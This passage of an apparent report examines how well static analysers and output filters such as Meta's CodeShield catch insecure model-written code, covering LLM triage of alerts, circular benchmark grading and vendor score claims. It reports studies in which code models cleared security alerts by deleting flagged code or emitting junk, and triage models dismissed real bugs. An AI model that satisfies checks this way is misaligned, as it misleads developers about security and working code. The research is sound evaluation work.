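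At Facebook, the timing of alerts strongly affected whether developers fixed them. The company first ran its analyser Infer every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the alerts to developers, who fixed almost none, although the engineers behind Infer believed that fewer than 20% of the alerts were false. When Infer began commenting during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. They were already thinking about the code, and the alerts concerned changes they had just made. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change.

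Facebook accepts more false alarms for security flaws than for other bugs. During code review, security alerts go to an on-call security engineer, who can comment on the change. Facebook reports that its security analyser, Zoncolan, detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. That figure can only include bugs that somebody eventually found, so the true recall may be lower.

More recent figures come from the Chinese technology company Tencent, where developers must review every alert before a change can go through. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alerts from its advertising software, dated between September 2024 and June 2025. Reviewers had judged 328 of them (76%) false. Each alert takes a developer 10 to 20 minutes to inspect, so the false ones would have taken between 55 and 109 hours, or roughly 30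 to 60 minutes for every real bug.

These alerts were about common programming errors, such as division by zero, and the study wasn't specifically about model-written code. But if models produce code faster than people and the alert rate per line stays the same, the same reviewers will have more false alarms to check.

### How much reading alerts save

An alert can be useful without identifying the flaw if it leads a reviewer to the right function. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, ran five free analysers on 815 code changes that had each contributed to a known vulnerability in a C or C++ program. Flawfinder, the tool that covered the most changes, raised an alert in at least one vulnerable function in 52% of them. The five tools together did so in 78%.

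These percentages seem to be based on the 697 changes, out of 815, in which the researchers could identify a vulnerable function. The five tools covered 541 changes, which is 78% of 697 but 66% of 815.

The tools raised 7,564 alerts in vulnerable functions. The researchers checked a sample of 400 and judged 76% irrelevant to the vulnerability and 7% relevant. In the other 17%, either the line or the warning was relevant, but not both. On average, the tools together raised 14 alerts in the vulnerable functions of each change they covered. At the sampled rate, about one of these would have been relevant, though some of the others may have pointed to different problems. The sample left out alerts in safe functions, which a reviewer would also have had to read.

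Charoenwet and colleagues calculated that a reviewer who worked through a change from top to bottom would read an average of 25% of the code in the changed functions before reaching the first vulnerable one. Starting with the functions where CodeQL raised the most alerts per line would lower this to about 22%, a relative reduction of 13%. The median change in the study had 531 lines in its changed functions, so the reviewer would read about 18 fewer lines.

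Flawfinder was less helpful, despite covering the most changes. Starting with the functions where it raised the most alerts would have increased the amount of code to read by about 8%, partly because it raised so many alerts. Ordering functions by the severity of CodeQL's alerts reduced the amount by only about 2%, which is a reason for caution about filters that use a severity threshold.

These are calculations, and no reviewers took part. Reviewers might read a change in a different order, or trust an unflagged function too much.

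### Letting a language model dismiss alerts

Some companies have a language model check a static analyser's alerts before a person sees them, a step called triage. On the Tencent alerts, Du and colleagues found that methods combining a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. The language-model methods they tested cost at most 12 US cents and took under two minutes per alert. In their abstract, they report that recall stayed "high" but give no figure. The figure matters because a reviewer may never see a real bug that the model dismisses.

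Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, counted both kinds of outcome. They used 200 alerts about Android device drivers, of which 160 were false and 40 were real bugs, and compared four triage methods, all using GPT-5.5:

| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 | 73% |
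| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76% |
| BugLens, an earlier triage system | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT, their own system | 102 | 0 | 71% |

Telling Codex to be cautious kept it from dismissing seven real bugs and left people only one more false alarm to check. But Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

In the first three methods, the language model makes the final decision about each alert. In EVIDENT, the model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code. Automatic checks reject this program if it restricts the possible inputs or skips part of the path to the suspected error. A precise static analyser then examines the program, and EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if the analyser can rule out the error. When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 the analyser's results and let it decide, it dismissed four real bugs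 and slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did.

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table even though it is the only method that kept every real bug. Accuracy gives the same weight to dismissing a false alarm as to keeping a real bug, and false alarms were four times as common.

EVIDENT dismissed none of the 40 real bugs, but that result may not hold elsewhere. With so few bugs, the true rate of wrongful dismissals could plausibly be as high as 7%. The researchers also developed EVIDENT's checks on the same 200 alerts, although with a different model. EVIDENT takes about ten minutes per alert, which could suit code review but not a chatbot.

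Triage can make a filter look better while it catches fewer vulnerabilities. If Codex dismissed the invented filter's alerts at the rates in the first row, 110 of the 200 correct alerts and about 14 of the 60 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 77% to 89%, but recall would fall from 50% to 27.5%.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to audit C and C++ functions using notes from a static analyser, some of which were false. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, and only the false assurances significantly reduced their accuracy. An LLM reviewer may therefore need a separate step to check the analyser's assurances. Such a step clearly helped one of the two models Liu and Gao tested it on.

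### Sending alerts back to the model

Models can be much less critical of false alarms when they are writing the code. Semgrep flags the setting that lets a server accept outside connections, but BaxBench requires that setting. Lunghi and colleagues used their line-by-line method to send models this alert and told them to follow the advice only if it didn't conflict with the task. The models still removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the application had worked without guidance.

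As a result, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Another method, FDSP, has the model finish the program and then repair it using Bandit's report. FDSP also led the model to rewrite the setting, and the share of working applications fell to 2.4%.

Developers can ignore a false alarm and leave the program unchanged, but a model that acts on one can break it. The damage may be hard to notice. For example, if the model makes a server refuse outside connections, the server can still seem to work on the developer's own computer.

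On RiskyPy, the line-by-line method did help DeepSeek. The share of programs that worked fell from 96% to 82%, but the share judged secure rose enough to outweigh this. Two other methods produced similar gains but used different amounts of resources. The cost columns show resource use as a multiple of use without guidance. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces.

| Method | Uses an analyser | Working and secure | Tokens produced | Time taken |
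|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No | 52.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Line by line | Yes | 64.4% | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| FDSP | Yes | 66.2% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises its own code) | No | 63.5% | 18.3 | 18.0 |

The analyser's main advantage over self-criticism was therefore that the line-by-line method used less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine for about the same result. The time saving was smaller, because the system had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the model after each alert.

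Whether an alert helped depended on the model and on the change the alert called for. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the line-by-line method made a working but insecure program secure, minus the percentage in which it broke the program. The results combine all three benchmarks.

| Subject of the alert | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Running text as code | +64 | −33 |
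| Loading data in an unsafe format | +42 | −21 |
| Using an unsafe XML parser | +28 | +3 |
| Running a command through the system shell | −2 | −4 |
| Accepting outside connections | −23 | −16 |

The XML parser is the easiest of these to fix, because the model can usually replace it with a safer version and leave the rest of the program alone. A program that runs text as code often needs restructuring. DeepSeek usually managed this, but Qwen2.5-72B often removed the flagged code without building a working replacement. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-Coder-14B is about a fifth the size of Qwen2.5-72B but had similar results on RiskyPy. The alert about outside connections never led to a secure, working program.

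Semgrep's severity ratings didn't predict which alerts would help. The XML rule and the shell-command rule both have the highest rating, but only the XML rule helped more than one model. The evidence is limited, however, because only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted a model, and the result for unsafe data formats is based on only 12 cases for DeepSeek and 14 for Qwen2.5-72B.

Most alerts made no useful difference. With DeepSeek, 18% of cases ended in a secure, working program and 9% in a broken one. In another 8%, the alert disappeared but the program was still insecure. In the largest group, 62%, the alert remained or the program had been secure from the start. This group can include secure programs that the model broke while responding to a false alarm, so the 9% may understate how often the model broke programs.

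Models don't follow every alert. Many RiskyPy tasks involve fetching a web address that the user supplies, which a Semgrep rule flags. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of those cases, often correctly, because the task required fetching the address.

Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them didn't work reliably. They also recommend sending it only alerts with a clear, local fix. On SecEvalPlus, even perfect responses to alerts would have helped little, because the analysers flagged few of the insecure programs.

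The models in this study wrote single files and didn't work as agents. An agent that ran the project's tests might notice that its server had become unreachable and restore the setting, but only if the tests connected to the server from outside.

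## Why published efficacy figures run high

Meta reports that the rules behind *CodeShield* catch 79% of insecure model-written code and that 96% of their alerts are correct. Firouzi and Ghafari measured a recall of 34% for CodeQL and 54% for Semgrep. Meta's rules could be better, but Meta also chose its test cases in a way that would raise a detector's measured recall even if its rules were no better than others.

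### Where 96% and 79% come from

Both figures come from the 2023 paper in which Bhatt and colleagues introduced CyberSecEval, a benchmark of how often language models write insecure code. They ran the Insecure Code Detector, the rule library that *CodeShield* now uses, on a large collection of open-source code and based a prompt on each line it flagged. For an "autocomplete" prompt, the model continues from the ten lines before the flagged one. For an "instruct" prompt, another language model turns the flagged line and its surroundings into a description of a programming task, and the tested model writes code from that description. The detector then scans the answers, and those it doesn't flag count as secure.

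Bhatt and colleagues tested how reliable those verdicts were by labelling 50 answers by hand in each of eight programming languages and comparing the labels with the detector's alerts. The 96% and 79% are the overall results for these 400 answers.

People labeled the output in this check, but the prompts came from code that the detector had flagged. Each prompt leads up to a place where a programmer wrote code that matched one of the detector's rules. A model that makes the same mistake there will often write it in a similar form. No prompt targets a flaw that the detector has no rule for, so such flaws appear in the output only by chance.

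Suppose a detector catches 80% of the flaws it has a rule for and none of the others. If it has rules for half of the flaws in everyday code, its recall there is 40%. If prompts built from its own alerts raise that share to 95%, the same detector's recall on the code generated from them is 76%. Nobody has published the real shares for Meta's detector, so the size of the effect on its reported 79% recall is unknown.

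The choice of cases doesn't favour precision in the same way. When the detector raised a false alarm on open-source code, that line also became a prompt, and a model that wrote something similar would set off the same false alarm. The 96% precision is therefore harder to attribute to the choice of cases. But it is also harder to interpret, because some alerts counted as correct may concern poor practices that nobody could exploit.

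The paper doesn't report how many of the 400 answers were insecure. Across the whole benchmark, the detector flagged about 30% of answers. If it flagged the same share of the sample, it flagged about 120 answers, 115 of them correctly, and missed about 31 of 146 insecure answers. The overall recall would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For a single language, with about 18 insecure answers, the margin would be about 19 points, so a company that mostly writes PHP, for example, would learn little from the PHP result.

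Bhatt and colleagues call these figures imperfect but "sufficient" for judging a model's overall tendency to write insecure code over hundreds of test cases. That is reasonable, because a detector that misses about a fifth of every model's insecure answers can still rank the models. But a filter has to be right about individual programs.

### From the detector to the filter

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* repeated the same numbers in 2024, in the section that recommends *CodeShield*. It describes the same check, with 50 hand-labelled answers per language, and attributes the result to the detector that "powers" *CodeShield*. It reports no separate test of the finished two-tier filter.

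The paper warns that the filter is no panacea and that the insecure-code tests focus on obviously insecure practices, not on subtle bugs that depend on complex program logic. Recall on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter catches subtle bugs.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Meta says that *CodeShield* identifies its roughly 190 patterns "with an accuracy of 90%". Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct, including those on safe code, so this doesn't necessarily mean that *CodeShield* catches 90% of insecure code. With the counts estimated above, the detector would have made about 36 mistakes in 400 answers, an accuracy of 91%. The 90% may therefore restate the same measurement, although the paper doesn't explain where it comes from.

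By June 2026, the figures had reached guides for developers. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post about adding Meta's security tools to a coding agent, says that *CodeShield* achieved 96% precision and 79% recall on "a labelled dataset of insecure code completions". The post attributes the detector's scores to the filter and doesn't mention that the detector was used to help choose the cases.

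### Prompts that called for insecure code

Another problem with CyberSecEval was that some prompts required insecure code, and others contained names or comments that hinted at the insecure solution. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues examined these flaws in *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024), and *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) summarises their findings. Removing the prompts that required insecure code raised the share of secure answers by 10.4 percentage points, and removing the hints raised it by 17.7 points. Hariharan and colleagues released a corrected benchmark of 1,404 prompts, Instruct Prime.

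These numbers measure the security of the models' code, not the detector's recall. They show that the original benchmark made models look less secure than they were, which also makes a filter seem more necessary. The faulty prompts probably made the detector look better too. If a prompt requires an outdated hash function by name, a model that follows it will write the exact text that a simple rule looks for. Some of the 400 hand-labelled answers may have come from such prompts.

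A new hand check on the corrected prompts would show how much difference this made. Datta and colleagues used Instruct Prime to test five models, but they measured security by the detector's verdicts and did not report a new estimate of its recall.

*CAT-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves information to help models write safer code, still uses CyberSecEval as its main benchmark, with the detector as the grader. The paper also reports results on CodeGuard+, a set of 103 tasks with functional tests and CodeQL security checks. This second test matters because a method that merely satisfies Meta's rules might not do as well with another analyser, or might produce programs that don't work.

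### Grading with the tool that guided the model

An evaluation is circular if the filter, or a closely related tool, helped to choose the test cases or grade the answers. The hand check of Meta's detector was circular only in its choice of cases. CyberSecEval's scores for models are circular in both respects when used to show that the detector makes code safer. If CodeShield blocked every answer the detector flagged, CyberSecEval would count all the remaining answers as secure, however many vulnerabilities they contained.

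Efficacy figures can also run high when the same detector guides revisions and grades the results. Datta and colleagues gave each model the detector's findings on its own code, asked for a revision, and repeated this three times. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Because the same detector graded the final code, the experiment can't show how much of that 8.7-point gain came from removing vulnerabilities and how much from avoiding the detector's patterns.

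The RiskyPy experiment by Lunghi and colleagues shows the difference, because they graded the same programs both by the alerts the programs raised and with an independent LLM judge. For each method, the table gives the percentage-point change from the unguided model in the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts, and in the share that worked and were secure. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

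| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: no alerts | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: secure | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: no alerts | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: secure | Qwen2.5-72B: no alerts | Qwen2.5-72B: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4* | −4.1 | +43.8* | +13.7* | +27.9* | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8* | −4.1 | +48.4* | +9.1 | +29.7* | −4.6 |
| Warning as a comment in the code | +24.7* | 0.0 | +12.3* | −6.8 | +28.8* | +0.5 |
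| Line by line, warning in the prompt | +21.9* | −2.7 | +47.0* | +11.9* | +25.1* | −4.1 |
| Self-Refine, no analyser | 0.0 | 0.0 | +16.4* | +11.0* | −0.5 | −9.1 |

The 12 comparisons described earlier cover the four methods that use an analyser. The alert-free share rose significantly in all 12, by about 30 points on average. The secure share rose by an average of 0.4 points across the 12 comparisons, with significant gains in only two. It fell in seven, although none of those falls was significant.

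According to the judge, DeepSeek gained almost as much from Self-Refine as from the line-by-line method. Counting the analyser's warnings instead would make the line-by-line method look nearly three times as good as Self-Refine, because only the line-by-line method had received those warnings.

The analysers' false alarms and missed flaws both contribute to the gap. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs flagged on RiskyPy were secure according to the judge, so clearing those alerts improved the alert-based score without removing a vulnerability. In 9% to 12% of the cases in which an alert interrupted the line-by-line method, the final program worked and no longer set off that alert but was still insecure.

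Grading with a second analyser may not solve the problem. When Semgrep guided the models, Bandit's alerts fell too. Lunghi and colleagues consider this weak evidence of better security, because the two tools have similar rules for the most common patterns in these tasks, such as running text as code.

The small number of tasks and the judge's mistakes may hide modest gains, but they wouldn't easily explain why one measure rose by 30 points on average while the other barely moved.

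### Credit for useless code

The easiest way to clear an alert is to delete the code that caused it. A test that counts alerts without checking whether the program still works treats the deletion as a security improvement.

PromSec, one of the methods Lunghi and colleagues tested, repeatedly rewrites the prompt to try to get code that raises fewer alerts. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on RiskyPy, it increased the share of programs judged secure from 48% to 68%, but only one of the 73 programs worked. Lunghi and colleagues had to train part of PromSec themselves because its inventors hadn't released a trained version, so the original might do better.

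*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found similar failures in four published methods: PromSec, SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on secure and insecure examples, while CodeGuard+ adds security instructions to the prompt and changes how the model selects each token. (The CodeGuard+ benchmark comes from the same project.) None of the four is an output filter, but PromSec relies on Bandit's alerts much as a filter that sends code back to the model does.

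Researchers had usually tested such methods for security on one set of tasks and for working code on another, so a method could score well on security by writing harmless code that did nothing. Dai and colleagues instead checked both properties on the same answers, using more than 2,300 Python tasks with functional tests.

On the BigCodeBench tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, PromSec raised the share of programs without an alert by about 9 percentage points, whether measured by Bandit or by another analyser, Bearer. But the share that passed all the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed the tests and raised no alerts from any of three analysers fell from 32% to 24%, so the method made the overall result worse even though both security scores improved.

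Dai and colleagues then read the programs from another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, that had worked but raised alerts before a method was applied and that raised no alerts but no longer worked afterwards. The counts below come from their percentages:

| Method | Programs that lost their alerts and stopped working | Risky code deleted | Junk or irrelevant code | Still vulnerable, but missed by the analysers |
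|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 5 | 0 |

Deletion accounts for 143 of the 183 cases, or 78%. In one example, CodeGuard+ left only the import statements and the first line of the function. Another 25 cases were junk, some of it a single word repeated. The remaining 15 had other defects, such as missing imports.

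Datta and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting incomplete code and plain text as insecure. They used GPT-4o to identify such answers, because the detector would otherwise have passed an answer that contained no code. But they didn't run functional tests, so a complete program that did the wrong job could still count as secure.

### When the grader misses most of the flaws

Dai and colleagues also show how a weak grader can produce high security scores. CodeQL passed nearly 100% of the programs from every model they tested, with or without a security method. Bearer and Bandit passed about 25 percentage points fewer for most models. For one combination of model and method on BigCodeBench, CodeQL passed 99% of programs, Bearer 65% and Bandit 75%.

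The lower scores aren't necessarily closer to the truth, since Bearer and Bandit raise false alarms too. To find out, Dai and colleagues inspected a sample of programs from one model by hand, and also had two language models review them. They give the sample size as 44, but the results for each reviewer add up to 42:

| Tool | Vulnerable programs flagged, out of 21 | Safe programs flagged, out of 21 |
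|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

The paper's introduction says that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In this sample it missed 19 of 21, or 90%. The larger figure comes from very few programs, all from one model with one method applied, so it isn't a general estimate of CodeQL's recall. But it shows how code can receive a near-perfect security score while half of the programs in a hand-checked sample are vulnerable.

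Some of the labels behind these results are open to dispute. The paper's main example of a flaw that CodeQL missed is a function that runs a script supplied by its caller without checking it for malicious commands. The task had asked for a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can choose the script.

The language models show the opposite problem. Llama's recall was 100% because it flagged every program as vulnerable. A vendor could truthfully publish that recall alone, even though Llama's alerts carried no information about which programs were vulnerable. Dai and colleagues describe the models' false-positive rate as "nearly 50%", which is roughly the share of the models' alerts that were wrong. Measured as the share of safe programs flagged, the rate was 86% for Qwen and 100% for Llama.

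### Tuning to public benchmarks

When developers use a public benchmark's test cases to improve a tool, a high score on those cases is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on code they have never seen. This kind of tuning needn't involve cheating. SonarSource calls the OWASP Benchmark a great set of test cases to "bootstrap" its analyser, and says that chasing the score was never the aim.

Vendors can also revise a benchmark's answer key. In *Enhancing SAST Detection*, Gigleux, a product manager at one vendor, reports that its 2019 product found 85% of the vulnerabilities in the OWASP Benchmark and that only 1% of its alerts were wrong, which gives an F1 score of about 91%. These figures probably cover the injection cases left after the vendor discarded those it disputed. Li and colleagues gave the vendor's analyser an F1 score of 27% on the same benchmark.

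The two tests also used different products. SonarSource scored its commercial Developer Edition, whereas Li and colleagues tested only free tools. The published numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from the edition and how much from the choice of cases, but neither figure is a safe guide to how well the other product performs.

In 2023, the company set out to score its analyser on the three most popular Java test projects that met its criteria, one of which was that the projects contain problems a static analyser can detect. Gigleux explains that the company wrote its own list of the alerts a tool should raise, and marked any case on which it disagreed with a benchmark as one where no alert was expected.

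Some of these exclusions are clearly fair. Tristant's *Java SAST Benchmarks* describes a lesson in WebGoat, a training application, that is supposed to show how an attacker can make a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. The code only compares the user's text with the expected answer and never sends a request, so an analyser has nothing to find. By the company's count, 11 of WebGoat's 28 lessons either fake the vulnerability or depend on business logic, meaning the rules for what the application should allow.

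Other exclusions remove real weaknesses because static analysis handles them badly. The company left out about 7% of the OWASP Benchmark's cases as pure business logic. In Tristant's example, a program lets a visitor set a stored value called `userid`, which might let the visitor impersonate somebody else. If the value were called `lang`, the same code might only save a language preference, so it makes sense for the product not to flag the pattern. But a buyer who wants to know how many flaws will get through needs those cases in the test. If they made up 7% of the vulnerable cases and the tool missed all of them, 90% recall on the rest would mean 84% recall on the full set.

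Published false-alarm figures can also depend on human review. In *Sonar's Scoring on the Top 3 Java SAST Benchmarks*, Gigleux explains that Sonar's analyser marks some code as a "Security Hotspot", which a person has to review. For the benchmark, Sonar simulates that review by supplying a file that lists the safe hotspots. The resulting score therefore describes the analyser together with a reviewer who dismisses those alerts correctly, whereas an output filter that blocks code automatically has no such reviewer.

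SonarSource publishes its lists of expected alerts and invites corrections, so outsiders can reproduce the scores and dispute individual cases. Gigleux says vendors usually make accuracy claims without providing anything that would let others check them.

### Restrictions on publishing comparisons

Some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose published comparison in the 1980s displeased Oracle. A vendor with such a clause can advertise its own results and stop customers from publishing unfavourable ones, which would raise the average published figure.

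Nobody has measured how large this effect is for security scanners, but independent comparisons often leave out commercial products or hide their names. Lipp and colleagues don't identify the commercial analyser that did best in their test, Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi call their three products A, B and C, and NIST's sixth exposition also uses letters. Licence terms are one possible reason. Another is that a vendor may agree to take part only if it isn't named. Buyers can learn from these studies how commercial tools perform in general, but can't use them to check a particular vendor's claim.

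### The vendors' case against outside tests

Vendors can reply that independent figures run low, partly because outside researchers often use default rules that a customer would tune. Lunghi and colleagues used default rules, and they add that more precise data-flow analysis could also change their results.

The tasks may be unrepresentative too. Few companies would judge a filter mainly on SecEvalPlus, where the flaws rarely match any rule, or on BaxBench, which requires a setting that Semgrep flags. Dai and colleagues chose small and older models to match earlier research, and newer models make different mistakes. Gigleux adds that customers without time for a proper evaluation often try scanners on random GitHub projects, most of which have no published list of the flaws a tool should find. When customers complained that the analyser from Gigleux's company had missed something other tools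 reported, the company usually first replied that those alerts were false alarms, a dispute neither side can settle without agreed labels.

These are good reasons not to treat a low score from one outside test as a tool's true recall. Bennett and colleagues nearly tripled Semgrep's detection rate by writing rules for particular flaws. But someone has to find out what the default rules miss before writing new ones, and a company that installs a filter without tuning it will get the default performance.

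The objection that the tasks are atypical also applies to the vendors' own tests, because prompts built from a detector's alerts are no more typical of everyday requests than BaxBench's web servers are. None of the independent tests with known answers described in earlier sections measured CodeShield's recall, so they neither confirm nor refute the 79% figure.

### What vendors have disclosed from production

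Results from live use could settle much of this argument, but vendors have disclosed very little. Meta's *CodeShield* documentation reports how quickly the filter works in the company's production systems and how often the second tier runs. It doesn't report how many vulnerabilities the filter catches or misses there, or how often it flags safe code. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) confirms that Meta uses *CodeShield* in production as part of a larger set of security tools for AI agents, but its abstract gives no detection rate. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* says that the filter "has shown its utility" in making code from Meta's Llama models more secure, without giving a figure for the improvement.

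The most informative production figures come from Google's and Facebook's systems for scanning code written by human programmers. Both companies could use people's reactions to alerts or bugs discovered later. A chatbot's operator usually can't use either, because users copy the code elsewhere and the operator never sees what happens to it.

A filter's own logs can't fill this gap, because they don't distinguish missed vulnerabilities from safe code. There are therefore no field data on recall for any output filter discussed here, or on how many vulnerabilities these filters keep out of finished software.
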